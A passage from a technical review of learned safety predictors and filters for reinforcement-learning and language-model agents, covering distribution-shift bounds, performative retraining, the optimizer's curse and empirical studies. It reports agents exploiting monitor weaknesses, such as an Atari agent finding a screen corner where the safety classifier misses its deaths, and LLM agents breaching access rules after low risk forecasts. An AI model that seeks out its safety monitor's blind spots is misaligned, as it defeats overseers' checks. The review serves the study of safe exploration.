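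More data reduces the old-data error. Lipton and colleagues bound this error, with probability $1-\delta$, by $3200\,(V + \ln(1/\delta))/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of predictors is. A bound of this form requires independent samples and a class that contains a perfect predictor. It is also very conservative. With $V = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it guarantees an error below 1% only with about 4.2 million samples or more.

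The shift term does not depend on $N$, so collecting more records from the old policy would not reduce it. Suppose the new policy spends 30% of its time in states the old one never reached, and divides the rest among the old states in the same proportions as before. The shift term is then 0.6, and a predictor with an error of 1% on the old data could have an error of up to 61% in use, or 31% by the tighter version of the bound. These figures are worst cases, and the predictor might generalise well to the new states. The bound also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed hazards.

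In their main theorem, Lipton and colleagues assume that the training samples come from the states the agent will visit once it uses the new predictor. This is circular, because the predictor must be trained on those samples before the agent can use it. They correct this in the appendix, where they also argue that the shift term will shrink as learning settles, because successive predictors become more alike. The two-lane example shows why it may not shrink. The robot changes lanes when the score crosses 0.10, so predictors that output 0.11 and 0.09 are nearly identical but lead the robot to visit entirely different states.

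The shift term matters even more in their bound on lost reward, where they multiply it by the penalty multiplier and by a factor that grows with the planning horizon. Even without the horizon factor, a multiplier of 40 means a shift of 0.025 allows an average loss of 1 per step, the most the agent can earn in a step.

Kushwaha and Biron measured a collapse of this kind on simulated quadrotors. Their filter uses a learned model of how the quadrotor moves, plus a margin wide enough to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data from the collection policy. On new flights by that policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of errors. On policies produced by training, coverage fell as low as 3%, and in one three-dimensional tracking task the median was 31%. Coverage tended to be lower when a policy's actions were further from those of the collection policy in the same states, with rank correlations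 of −0.90 and −0.80 in two tasks. The inequality also covers this case if $s$ stands for a state-action pair.

The cause was too little variety in the actions. The collection policy was an already trained policy with slight random noise, and only about 3% of the variation in its actions was independent of the state, so the model could not separate the effect of the motors from the effect of the state. In one case it got the sign of a motor's effect wrong but was still accurate near the collection policy's own actions. In a three-dimensional task, collecting data with much more noise raised coverage on the most distant policies from 17–52% to 83–98%. A policy that stays far from the limits can be safe despite low coverage and a poor margin, because a model error matters only when the drone is close to a limit.

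### Errors that compound over time

An older result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, shows how the damage can grow with the length of a run. Suppose the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits, and each run has $T$ steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the program would make $\varepsilon T$ errors per run on average. But *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the program's actions influence which states it visits next. One error can take it to a state the expert never visited, which its training didn't cover, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too.

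*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and from then on the program can lose at most $T - t + 1$. Hence

$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

The difference is large for long runs, even with an error rate of only 0.1%:

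| Steps in a run | Expected cost if each error costs one step | Expected cost if the first error spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow with $T^2$ in some problems. Their DAgger algorithm aims for a low error rate on the states the *program* visits. If that rate is $\varepsilon$, and one error adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This avoids quadratic growth when the expert can get back on course within a few steps, because $u$ is then small. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a similar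 result for discounted rewards, where the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. These bounds describe worst cases, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports experiments in which the loss did not grow with the length of the task, as its theory predicts.

The argument carries over to a safety filter if a perfect filter takes the expert's place. Then $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the learned filter's decision differs from the perfect filter's, in the states the agent would reach using the perfect filter. The quadratic bound is relevant if a wrong decision can lead to states where the predictor is unreliable, and if the harm adds up with every further step. Kushwaha and Biron's filter can meet the second condition because, once the robot has broken a limit, the filter acts only to keep the violation from growing. A robot above its speed limit may therefore stay above it.

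A fall that ends the run is different because it counts only once. Runs with the learned filter and the perfect filter are identical until the first wrong decision, so the learned filter raises the chance of a fall by at most $\varepsilon T$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is an increase of up to ten percentage points, which is serious, but the bound grows only linearly with the number of steps.

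Neither version applies directly to a predictor tested only on random behaviour, because its error rate there can't stand in for $\varepsilon$.

### Retraining as performative prediction

The bounds so far don't establish whether the loop converges. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) observe in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that designers often assume it does and repeat the loop until nothing changes. The training states then match the states in use, and ordinary statistical guarantees apply. Tabbara and Sibai object that collecting runs with a half-trained filter can be expensive and unsafe. It is also not obvious that the process converges.

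Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse convergence for models whose predictions influence the data they will later face. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on an example $z$, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of examples that arises when the model is in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

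$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

so it is the best fit to the data that it generates itself, and retraining on those data returns the same model. The search for an optimal model takes into account that changing the model changes the data, whereas stability treats the current data as given.

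Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data from the last one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges under three assumptions:

- The data respond gradually: the distance between $\mathcal D(\theta)$ and $\mathcal D(\theta')$ is at most $\kappa\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$. They use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $m$ and so has a single clear minimum.
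- The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\kappa\beta/m$. If $\kappa < m/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model. With $\kappa\beta/m = 0.5$, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. Every stable model lies within $2L\kappa/m$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In a simulation of credit scoring, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adapted weakly to the model and diverged when they adapted strongly.

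If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the robot on the ledge drives slowly and never falls if its predicted risk is at least one half, and otherwise drives fast and always falls. After a slow run, retraining sets the prediction to 0. The robot then drives fast and falls, retraining sets the prediction to 1, and the cycle repeats. No stable predictor exists. The predictor with the lowest squared error on the runs it leads to always predicts one half. It keeps the robot slow and safe but overestimates the risk, which is zero at that speed.

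### Why a stable predictor need not be safe

A stable predictor can be right about a high risk. If it correctly gives the drop lane a 10% chance of a fall, and the reward outweighs the penalty, the robot takes that lane and falls in one run out of ten. Retraining produces the same 10% estimate, so the robot keeps taking the lane.

A stable predictor can also be wrong about a route the robot never takes. Suppose the robot always takes the lane with the lower predicted risk. The predictor gives the lane beside the drop its true risk of 10%, but gives the wall lane a risk of 30% when its true risk is 0. The robot then drives beside the drop and falls in 10% of runs. The new records contain nothing about the wall lane, so no other predictor fits them better, and this one is stable with an average squared error of 0.09. A predictor that gave the wall lane a risk of 0 would send the robot there,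 where it would never fall, and would have an error of 0. That predictor is also stable, so retraining can stay with whichever it reaches first. The uniqueness result does not apply because the records do not determine the prediction for the unused lane, which means the loss is not strongly convex.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains a more extreme example, in which retraining converges to the model with the *highest* performative risk even though the convergence condition holds. Finding the optimum would not guarantee safety either. Performative risk counts wrong predictions, so a fall predicted with certainty adds nothing to it.

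### Deep networks and sequential tasks

A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data distribution as depending on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This helps because common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the prediction.

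The response to a change in the predictor must still be gradual. If a filter uses a threshold, or the agent always takes the highest-valued action, a tiny change in a prediction can lead to a completely different route, and then no finite $\kappa$ exists. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. In the safety loop the agent is learning too, so the same predictor can produce very different records early and late in training.

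Performative reinforcement learning comes closer to this situation. It assumes that deploying a policy changes the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. A retrained filter fits this assumption if it counts as part of the environment, because the policy's data shape the next filter, which determines what the next policy's actions will do. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it.

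*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the standard retraining step. The algorithm looks for the visitation distribution $d$ over states and actions that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$$

in the current environment. Expected reward is linear in $d$ and has no curvature, so the squared term supplies the curvature that convergence needs. It does so by favouring policies that spread their visits evenly, which is an odd thing to encourage beside a drop. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies that are suboptimal, and seeks the optimal policy instead. That requires regularity conditions of its own.

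Another idea is to choose at random among several models, which removes the need for a gradual response in ordinary prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that the same does not hold for sequential tasks.

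Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages that the agent has to survive. Each stage offers the same two actions, one safe and one risky. Which action is risky depends on the version of the environment, and the environment switches to whichever version is worse for the policy in use. Suppose there are ten stages and the risky action fails 20% of the time. Mixing two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, but lean slightly in opposite directions, makes each version occur half the time. The agent then survives each stage 90% of the time and the whole chain 35% of the time. Changing the choice at any single stage gains practically nothing, so the mixture is *locally* stable. But an agent that chose the same action at every stage would survive every time in one version and 11% of the time in the other, an average of 55%. The mixture is therefore not *globally* stable, and Mandal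 shows that no other mixture is either. Committing to one action doesn't solve the problem, because the environment would then switch to the version in which that action is risky.

Local stability is always achievable, however abruptly the environment responds. For global stability, Mandal assumes that under any policy, the next-state probabilities differ from some fixed reference by at most $\rho$, summed over all next states. The algorithm then converges to within about $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)^3$ of stability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 100, so the guarantee is informative only if $\rho$ is below about 0.0001. A filter that switches from passing an action to blocking it can change the next state completely, which makes $\rho$ at least 1.

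## Why an accurate predictor can make an agent overconfident

A safety predictor can be accurate and calibrated on its training data and still underestimate the risk thirtyfold for the agent that relies on it. This can happen without any retraining if the agent goes where the predictor's risk estimates are too low.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. The wheeled robot now works on a raised platform. In each run it drives to one of three places: the interior, the strip near the edge, or a narrow ledge outside the railing, where the reward is highest. It then either returns or falls. A filter blocks any place with a predicted risk above 5%. The predictor outputs 1% for all three, so the filter accepts them all.

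| Place | Predicted risk | True risk | Random policy's visits | Trained agent's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 1% | 0.5% | 90% | 5% |
| Near the edge | 1% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| Ledge | 1% | 40% | 1% | 80% |

The average true risk depends on who is driving:

$$\text{random policy: } 0.90 \times 0.5\% + 0.09 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 1.03\%$$

$$\text{trained agent: } 0.05 \times 0.5\% + 0.15 \times 2\% + 0.80 \times 40\% = 32.3\%$$

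On the random policy's runs, a "safe" verdict is correct 98.97% of the time. The predicted risk of 1% is very close to the observed 1.03%, so a designer who checked accuracy and overall calibration would find nothing wrong. On the trained agent's runs, the same verdict is correct only 67.7% of the time, and the predicted risk is too low by a factor of 32. The actual average error is 31%, and the two-term error bound allows up to 86%.

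The random data contain evidence that the ledge is dangerous. It accounts for 1% of the visits but 39% of the falls, and 1,000 random runs would include about ten visits to the ledge and four falls from it. A flexible predictor would probably learn this, so the example needs a reason why this one did not. Its inputs may not show which side of the railing the robot is on, or there may have been too few runs. With only 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them went to the ledge.

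### When the effect disappears

Write $r(s)$ for the true risk in place $s$, and $\omega_{\text{old}}$ and $\omega_{\text{new}}$ for the shares of visits before and after training. The change in average risk is

$$\sum_s \left(\omega_{\text{new}}(s) - \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\right) r(s)$$

The average true risk across the agent's visits rises only if the agent shifts its visits towards places with a higher true risk. If the predictor's output does not rise too, the agent becomes overconfident about safety. Changing one feature of the example at a time shows how much each feature matters.

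| Change to the example | Trained agent's true risk |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| It goes to the ledge in only 10% of runs, to the edge in 15% and to the interior in 75% | 4.7% |
| The ledge is no more dangerous than the edge (2%) | 1.9% |
| The predictor outputs 40% for the ledge, so the filter blocks it, and the agent divides its runs 25% to 75% between interior and edge | 1.6% |
| The agent goes to the interior in 95% of runs, to the edge in 4% and to the ledge in 1% | 0.96% |
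| The agent stays in the interior | 0.5% |

In the last row, the predictor overestimates the risk by a factor of two. A change in where the agent goes can therefore make a predictor too cautious as well as too confident. The direction of the error depends on whether the reward lies in dangerous or safe places.

Better coverage would also expose the problem. If the random policy went to the ledge in 30% of runs, to the edge in 10% and to the interior in 60%, the average risk would be 12.5%. A calibrated predictor with a single output would output 12.5%, and the filter would then block all three places, which would make it useless, but nobody would mistakenly think it was safe.

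### Errors where the data are thin

Training barely penalises a model's errors in situations that are rare in the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how bad a policy can be when it is optimised against a learned reward model with such errors. The paper measures a policy's *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low error on its training data but the policy that is optimal according to the model has high regret. The same reasoning applies to a safety predictor used as a penalty, because the penalty becomes part of the reward that the agent maximises.

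They begin with a positive result. If the training data give every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. The average error $\varepsilon$, as a share of the range of possible rewards, has to satisfy

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Here $L$ is the highest regret the designers will tolerate, and $D(s,a)$ is the share of the training data that each state-action pair receives. Range $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest reward for one step, and range $J$ is the difference in total discounted reward between the best and worst policies. Range $J$ cannot exceed range $R$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so the right-hand side is at most $\min D \cdot L/\sqrt 2$. If the rarest pair makes up one in a million training examples and the designers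 tolerate a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues also show that the bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

The negative result concerns a bad policy whose states and actions together make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. A model can assign very high rewards along that policy's route and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$ if it is right about everything else. An agent that optimises this model follows the bad policy. This could happen with the ledge, which gets only 1% of the random visits.

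Collecting the data more cleverly does not always help. If 100 bad routes share no states, no dataset can give each of them more than 1% of its examples. With an error tolerance of 1%, every possible dataset is therefore unsafe in this sense.

These worst-case theorems prove that a bad model with low error exists, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and he leaves open how many real failures such models cause.

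### The optimizer's curse

The predictor is wrong about the ledge because it has little data there. In the example, the agent goes to the ledge for the reward. When predictions differ from place to place, the agent is also drawn to places whose risk the predictor happens to underestimate.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. If three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates are unbiased with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. The analyst therefore overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.85, because picking the highest estimate tends to select an option whose value was overestimated.

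The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. The figures below, for three evenly spaced options, come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because a simulation error had made most of the original figures for disappointment too small.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
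|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An agent using a safety predictor favors the option with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten routes each have a true risk of 10%, and the predictor's estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The route with the lowest estimate will have a predicted risk of about 3.8% on average. With thirty routes, that average falls to about 1.8%. The chosen route's true risk is still 10%, and a test that averaged the predictor's errors over all the routes would find no bias.

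Choosing the option with the lowest predicted risk can make an agent overconfident even when data are plentiful. Sparse data make this worse, because options with larger prediction errors are more likely to have the lowest estimate. Suppose ten routes each carry a 10% risk. The predictor's estimates are exact for nine of them, but the tenth is unfamiliar, and the error in its estimate is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. A robot that always takes the route with the lowest estimate will take the unfamiliar one half the time, whenever the predictor underestimates its risk. The estimate is then too low by 3.2 points on average.

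Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, moving noisier estimates further. This requires knowing roughly how noisy each estimate is, which a predictor's output often doesn't show for inputs unlike its training data.

In reinforcement learning, the selection happens during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this process with a safety critic. When the critic underestimates the cost of a high-reward action, the action looks safe and the policy learns to take it. Even when the policy breaks its safety limit and training corrects it, the correction pushes it towards the actions with the lowest *estimated* cost, and the critic has underestimated the cost of some of those.

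The error then spreads to other states. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an underestimate for one state becomes the training target for the states that lead to that state. With a discount factor of 0.9, if selection makes every target one percentage point too low, the accumulated error can reach ten points. In the same paper, a standard algorithm that trains on old experience under a safety constraint severely underestimated its costs and did poorly at staying within the limit.

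### Confidence far from the data

A predictor that indicated when its predictions were uncertain would do much less harm, since a filter could block those cases. Neural networks often fail to indicate this uncertainty.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from ReLUs, the simple units that most image networks of the time used. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually stays in one region, where the score usually keeps rising or falling at a constant rate, so the network becomes almost certain of its prediction. Suppose the log-odds of danger fall by 0.5 for every robot-length along the ledge, and the predicted risk is 1% at the last place in the training data. Ten lengths further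 on, the predicted risk is 0.007%, although the predictor has no data from there. If the log-odds rose instead, the predictor would give an equally confident false alarm.

Later experiments complicate this account. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came to depend mostly on the fixed terms that each layer adds. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

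The constant may be an incautious answer for a safety predictor, although Kang and colleagues regard it as cautious. It is cautious for most classification problems because it spreads the probability over many classes. But if 1% of a safety predictor's training examples are dangerous, the best prediction it can make without using the input is a risk of 1%. The predictor in the constructed example outputs this value everywhere, including on the ledge.

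The mix of training examples therefore affects how cautious a filter is on unfamiliar states. In the training batches of Lipton and colleagues, half the examples were dangerous, so a network that reverted to its constant would output 50%, and most filters would block the action. But if designers rescaled the scores to match the real share of dangerous states, that 50% would become 1% again. The rescaling is correct on familiar states but removes the caution on unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the best answer without any information about the input is a safe one. They gave a classifier 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a network with no information scores highest by abstaining.

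It is hard to tell in advance which of the two patterns applies to a given robot. Hein and colleagues' argument concerns inputs that can grow without limit, which are more like the distances and speeds some predictors use. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with very many dimensions, so their results are closer to the case of a predictor that works from camera images.

### Overconfidence and risk-taking

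An agent with a safety predictor may also take more risk *because* it has the predictor. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) calls this *risk compensation* in people. Drivers with better brakes or seat belts are said to drive less carefully, which offsets some of the safety gain. The size of this effect in people has long been debated.

An overconfident agent is a different problem from an overconfident predictor, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a robot without a filter stays in the interior of a platform, where its risk of falling is 0.5%. Engineers then add a filter that prevents nine falls in ten, which lowers the risk on the ledge from 40% to 4%. At 4%, the reward on the ledge is worth the risk, so the robot moves there. Its risk is now eight times higher, even though a predictor that outputs 4% is correct. In contrast, suppose a delivery robot follows a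 fixed route with a true risk of 5%, and its new predictor outputs 1%. The predictor is overconfident, but the robot takes no more risk than before because its route doesn't change.

A designer can detect overconfidence by comparing the predicted risk with the agent's actual failure rate, but detecting extra risk-taking requires comparing the agent's failure rates with and without the predictor. A designer who makes only the first comparison will miss the extra risk that the robot takes on the ledge.

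An ordinary reinforcement learning agent pursues the highest reward available after any penalty or filter, and it doesn't trust or distrust its predictor. A language-model agent reads the forecast as text before it decides, so something more like misplaced trust is possible.

### Human intervention in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early test of a learned safety filter over a long period of training. The researchers wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every catastrophic action. Each time, the agent received a penalty and the game received a safe action instead. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set its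 threshold low, accepting many false alarms so that it would miss almost no hazards.

They had to decide what counted as a catastrophe, since nothing in an Atari game is really dangerous:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

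They chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, so neither the person nor the classifier needed any skill at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight learned to play well and had no catastrophes, while agents without it had more than ten thousand in each game. The blocking did not seem to slow learning.

The result was different in Road Runner, where agents often learn to die on purpose because dying at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to the level of an agent with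 no oversight.

Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier failed because the corner looked unlike its training images. If so, the classifier had little relevant data, and reward drew the agent toward the resulting errors. Only the first problem was present in the earlier spikes. The classifier missed some hazards then too, but those deaths coincided with low reward, and the agent moved on. In the corner, the agent gained reward when the classifier missed a hazard, so it kept coming back. The researchers describe the agent as randomly searching for inputs that fool the classifier.

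The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 |
| First classifier | 0.002 | 500 |
| Classifier retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Deaths fell twentyfold although the researchers added no new frames, so distribution shift was not the only cause. The old data, correctly labelled, were enough to prevent most of the deaths. Wrong labels are also hard to detect with a held-out test, since the same person labelled the held-out frames and will have made the same kinds of mistakes. However, the experiment compared only two classifiers, with no control retrained on the uncorrected labels, and another agent might have found the corner later, or never. The improved classifier also still let through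 one death in every 10,000 frames, a poor result for a method meant to allow none.

The Pong classifier, however, kept working when the agent changed. Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with different network designs, to one that used a different learning algorithm, and to one previously trained to *seek out* the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents mastered the game. The last agent provides the strongest evidence that the classifier transfers, because it differed most from the original.

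An accurate predictor does not have to make an agent overconfident. In Pong, danger depends on where the paddle is and which way it is about to move, and a new agent soon shows the classifier nearly every relevant case, so there is no unseen danger among the states the classifier accepts. A different agent changes how often each state occurs but hardly changes how often the classifier is wrong. The training data also came from an agent that was starting to learn while a person corrected it, which may have given the classifier a better sample than a random policy would have.

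### Forecasts as reassurance

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how language-model agents use safety forecasts. A second model, by default another copy of the agent's own model, predicts the consequences of a proposed action and gives it a risk score. The researchers compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a check before execution. If the check blocked an action, the agent had to revise and resubmit it. The agents were tested on digital office work and simulated household chores.

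The table gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the agents kept to the rules on tools, files and information in the office tasks.

| Agent's model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

The mandatory check helped all four models here, though it used about six times as many tokens per task. It was much less useful in the household tasks. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but it fell slightly for Qwen and GPT and fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

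Optional forecasts had mixed effects, some too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without forecasts three times, once as a baseline for each of three predictors, and its score varied between 76.8 and 78.8. A change of one or two points may therefore be noise. But Qwen's score fell with all three predictors, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points, and these larger drops are less likely to be noise.

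In the office tasks, forecasts influenced the agents without making them much safer. Agents that could request a forecast did so in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%.

Judging from their written reasoning, some agents seem to have taken a low score as reassurance. One agent prepared a compliance report, asked for a forecast, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. Another agent took a zero score as a sign that all the procedural conditions for a formal dispute were met and went ahead with its original plan, and that run also ended with a violation. Agents without forecasts sometimes spotted dangers themselves. For example, one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

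These few selected cases are weak evidence that reassurance is a general cause of violations. Nobody counted how often the pattern occurred, and nobody knows whether the same agents would have broken the same rules without a forecast. In a third case, an agent published a document after a zero-risk forecast without checking again. Earlier checks already supported publication and the evaluator found no violation, so the agent was relying on a correct forecast, as the system is designed to allow.

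When Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the predictors on recorded runs, some missed many of the risky actions but still had high accuracy, because most actions were harmless. Several missed considerably more when predicting further ahead than the next action.

A further experiment shows that a high safety score can be weak evidence of a good predictor. For Qwen, the researchers replaced each forecast's explanation with unrelated text but kept the verdict. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They then reversed the verdicts as well, so that the check passed actions the predictor rated risky and blocked those it rated safe. Task completion fell to 13.7, which left the agent few chances to break a rule, and the safety score rose to 90.1.

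Correct forecasts did not solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the predictor with a trial run of each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, Qwen scored 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictor. A trial run can confirm that one action is harmless, but the agent may still break a rule with a later action.

### Confident errors after a change of representation

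A predictor can also receive unfamiliar inputs when the world and the agent's route through it stay the same. Many safety classifiers for language models take as input an *embedding*, the list of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, rather than the text itself. If developers update the model, the same text may produce different numbers.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for toxic comments on embeddings from a small language model, then tested it on disturbed versions of the embeddings. On the original embeddings, the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. After the disturbance it did so about half the time, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with more than 80% confidence. Someone monitoring only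 the classifier's confidence could easily miss the failure.

The classifier takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and the further the sum is from zero, the more confident the verdict. A sum of 2 means an 88% probability that the comment is toxic. If random noise adds −5, the sum becomes −3, and the classifier is now 95% sure that the comment is harmless. Noise can therefore reverse the verdict without making the classifier any less confident.

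The critical disturbance was larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They call it 2%, or a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds an error of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, which together rotate it by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but weak evidence that ordinary updates are enough to cause this.

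A safety critic could face the same problem if it takes its inputs from a network that the agent is still training, because each update would change those inputs. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment has no agent, so it did not test this. Zhao and colleagues' agents act on predictions, but neither the agents nor the predictors learn from the results. Neither experiment could therefore show overconfidence that builds up over repeated rounds of acting and retraining.

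## Which mistakes the agent's own experience can correct

Retraining can correct a mistake only if the new records contain evidence of it. Suppose the ledge robot has a filter that blocks every move into a state its predictor labels dangerous. Of the four combinations of prediction and truth, only the two in which the predictor labels the state safe leave any evidence.

| Predictor's verdict | Truth | What happens | What the records show |
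|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The robot enters and nothing goes wrong | A clean visit |
| Safe | Dangerous (missed hazard) | The robot enters and sooner or later falls | A failure |
| Dangerous | Dangerous (correct warning) | The filter keeps the robot out | Nothing |
| Dangerous | Safe (false alarm) | The filter keeps the robot out | Nothing |

The robot gets *one-sided feedback* because it sees outcomes only for actions the predictor accepted. It discovers a missed hazard by falling, but it never discovers a false alarm because it doesn't try the blocked action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would lead to a state from which the agent could not stay safe indefinitely. Such a filter has no false alarms, but the robot could not confirm from its own records that a learned filter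 meets this standard.

There are two partial exceptions. If the agent visits states next to a blocked state without harm, the predictor may lower its risk estimate for the blocked state too. And some filters, such as Srinivasan and colleagues', let the agent act even when every action looks dangerous, so it occasionally tests a warning.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same asymmetry in people and organisations and called it the *hot stove effect*. Learners who repeat what worked are biased against options that look worse at first than they are. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but it also makes learners more likely to keep choosing options that are in fact bad.

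### Penalties, delays and missing records

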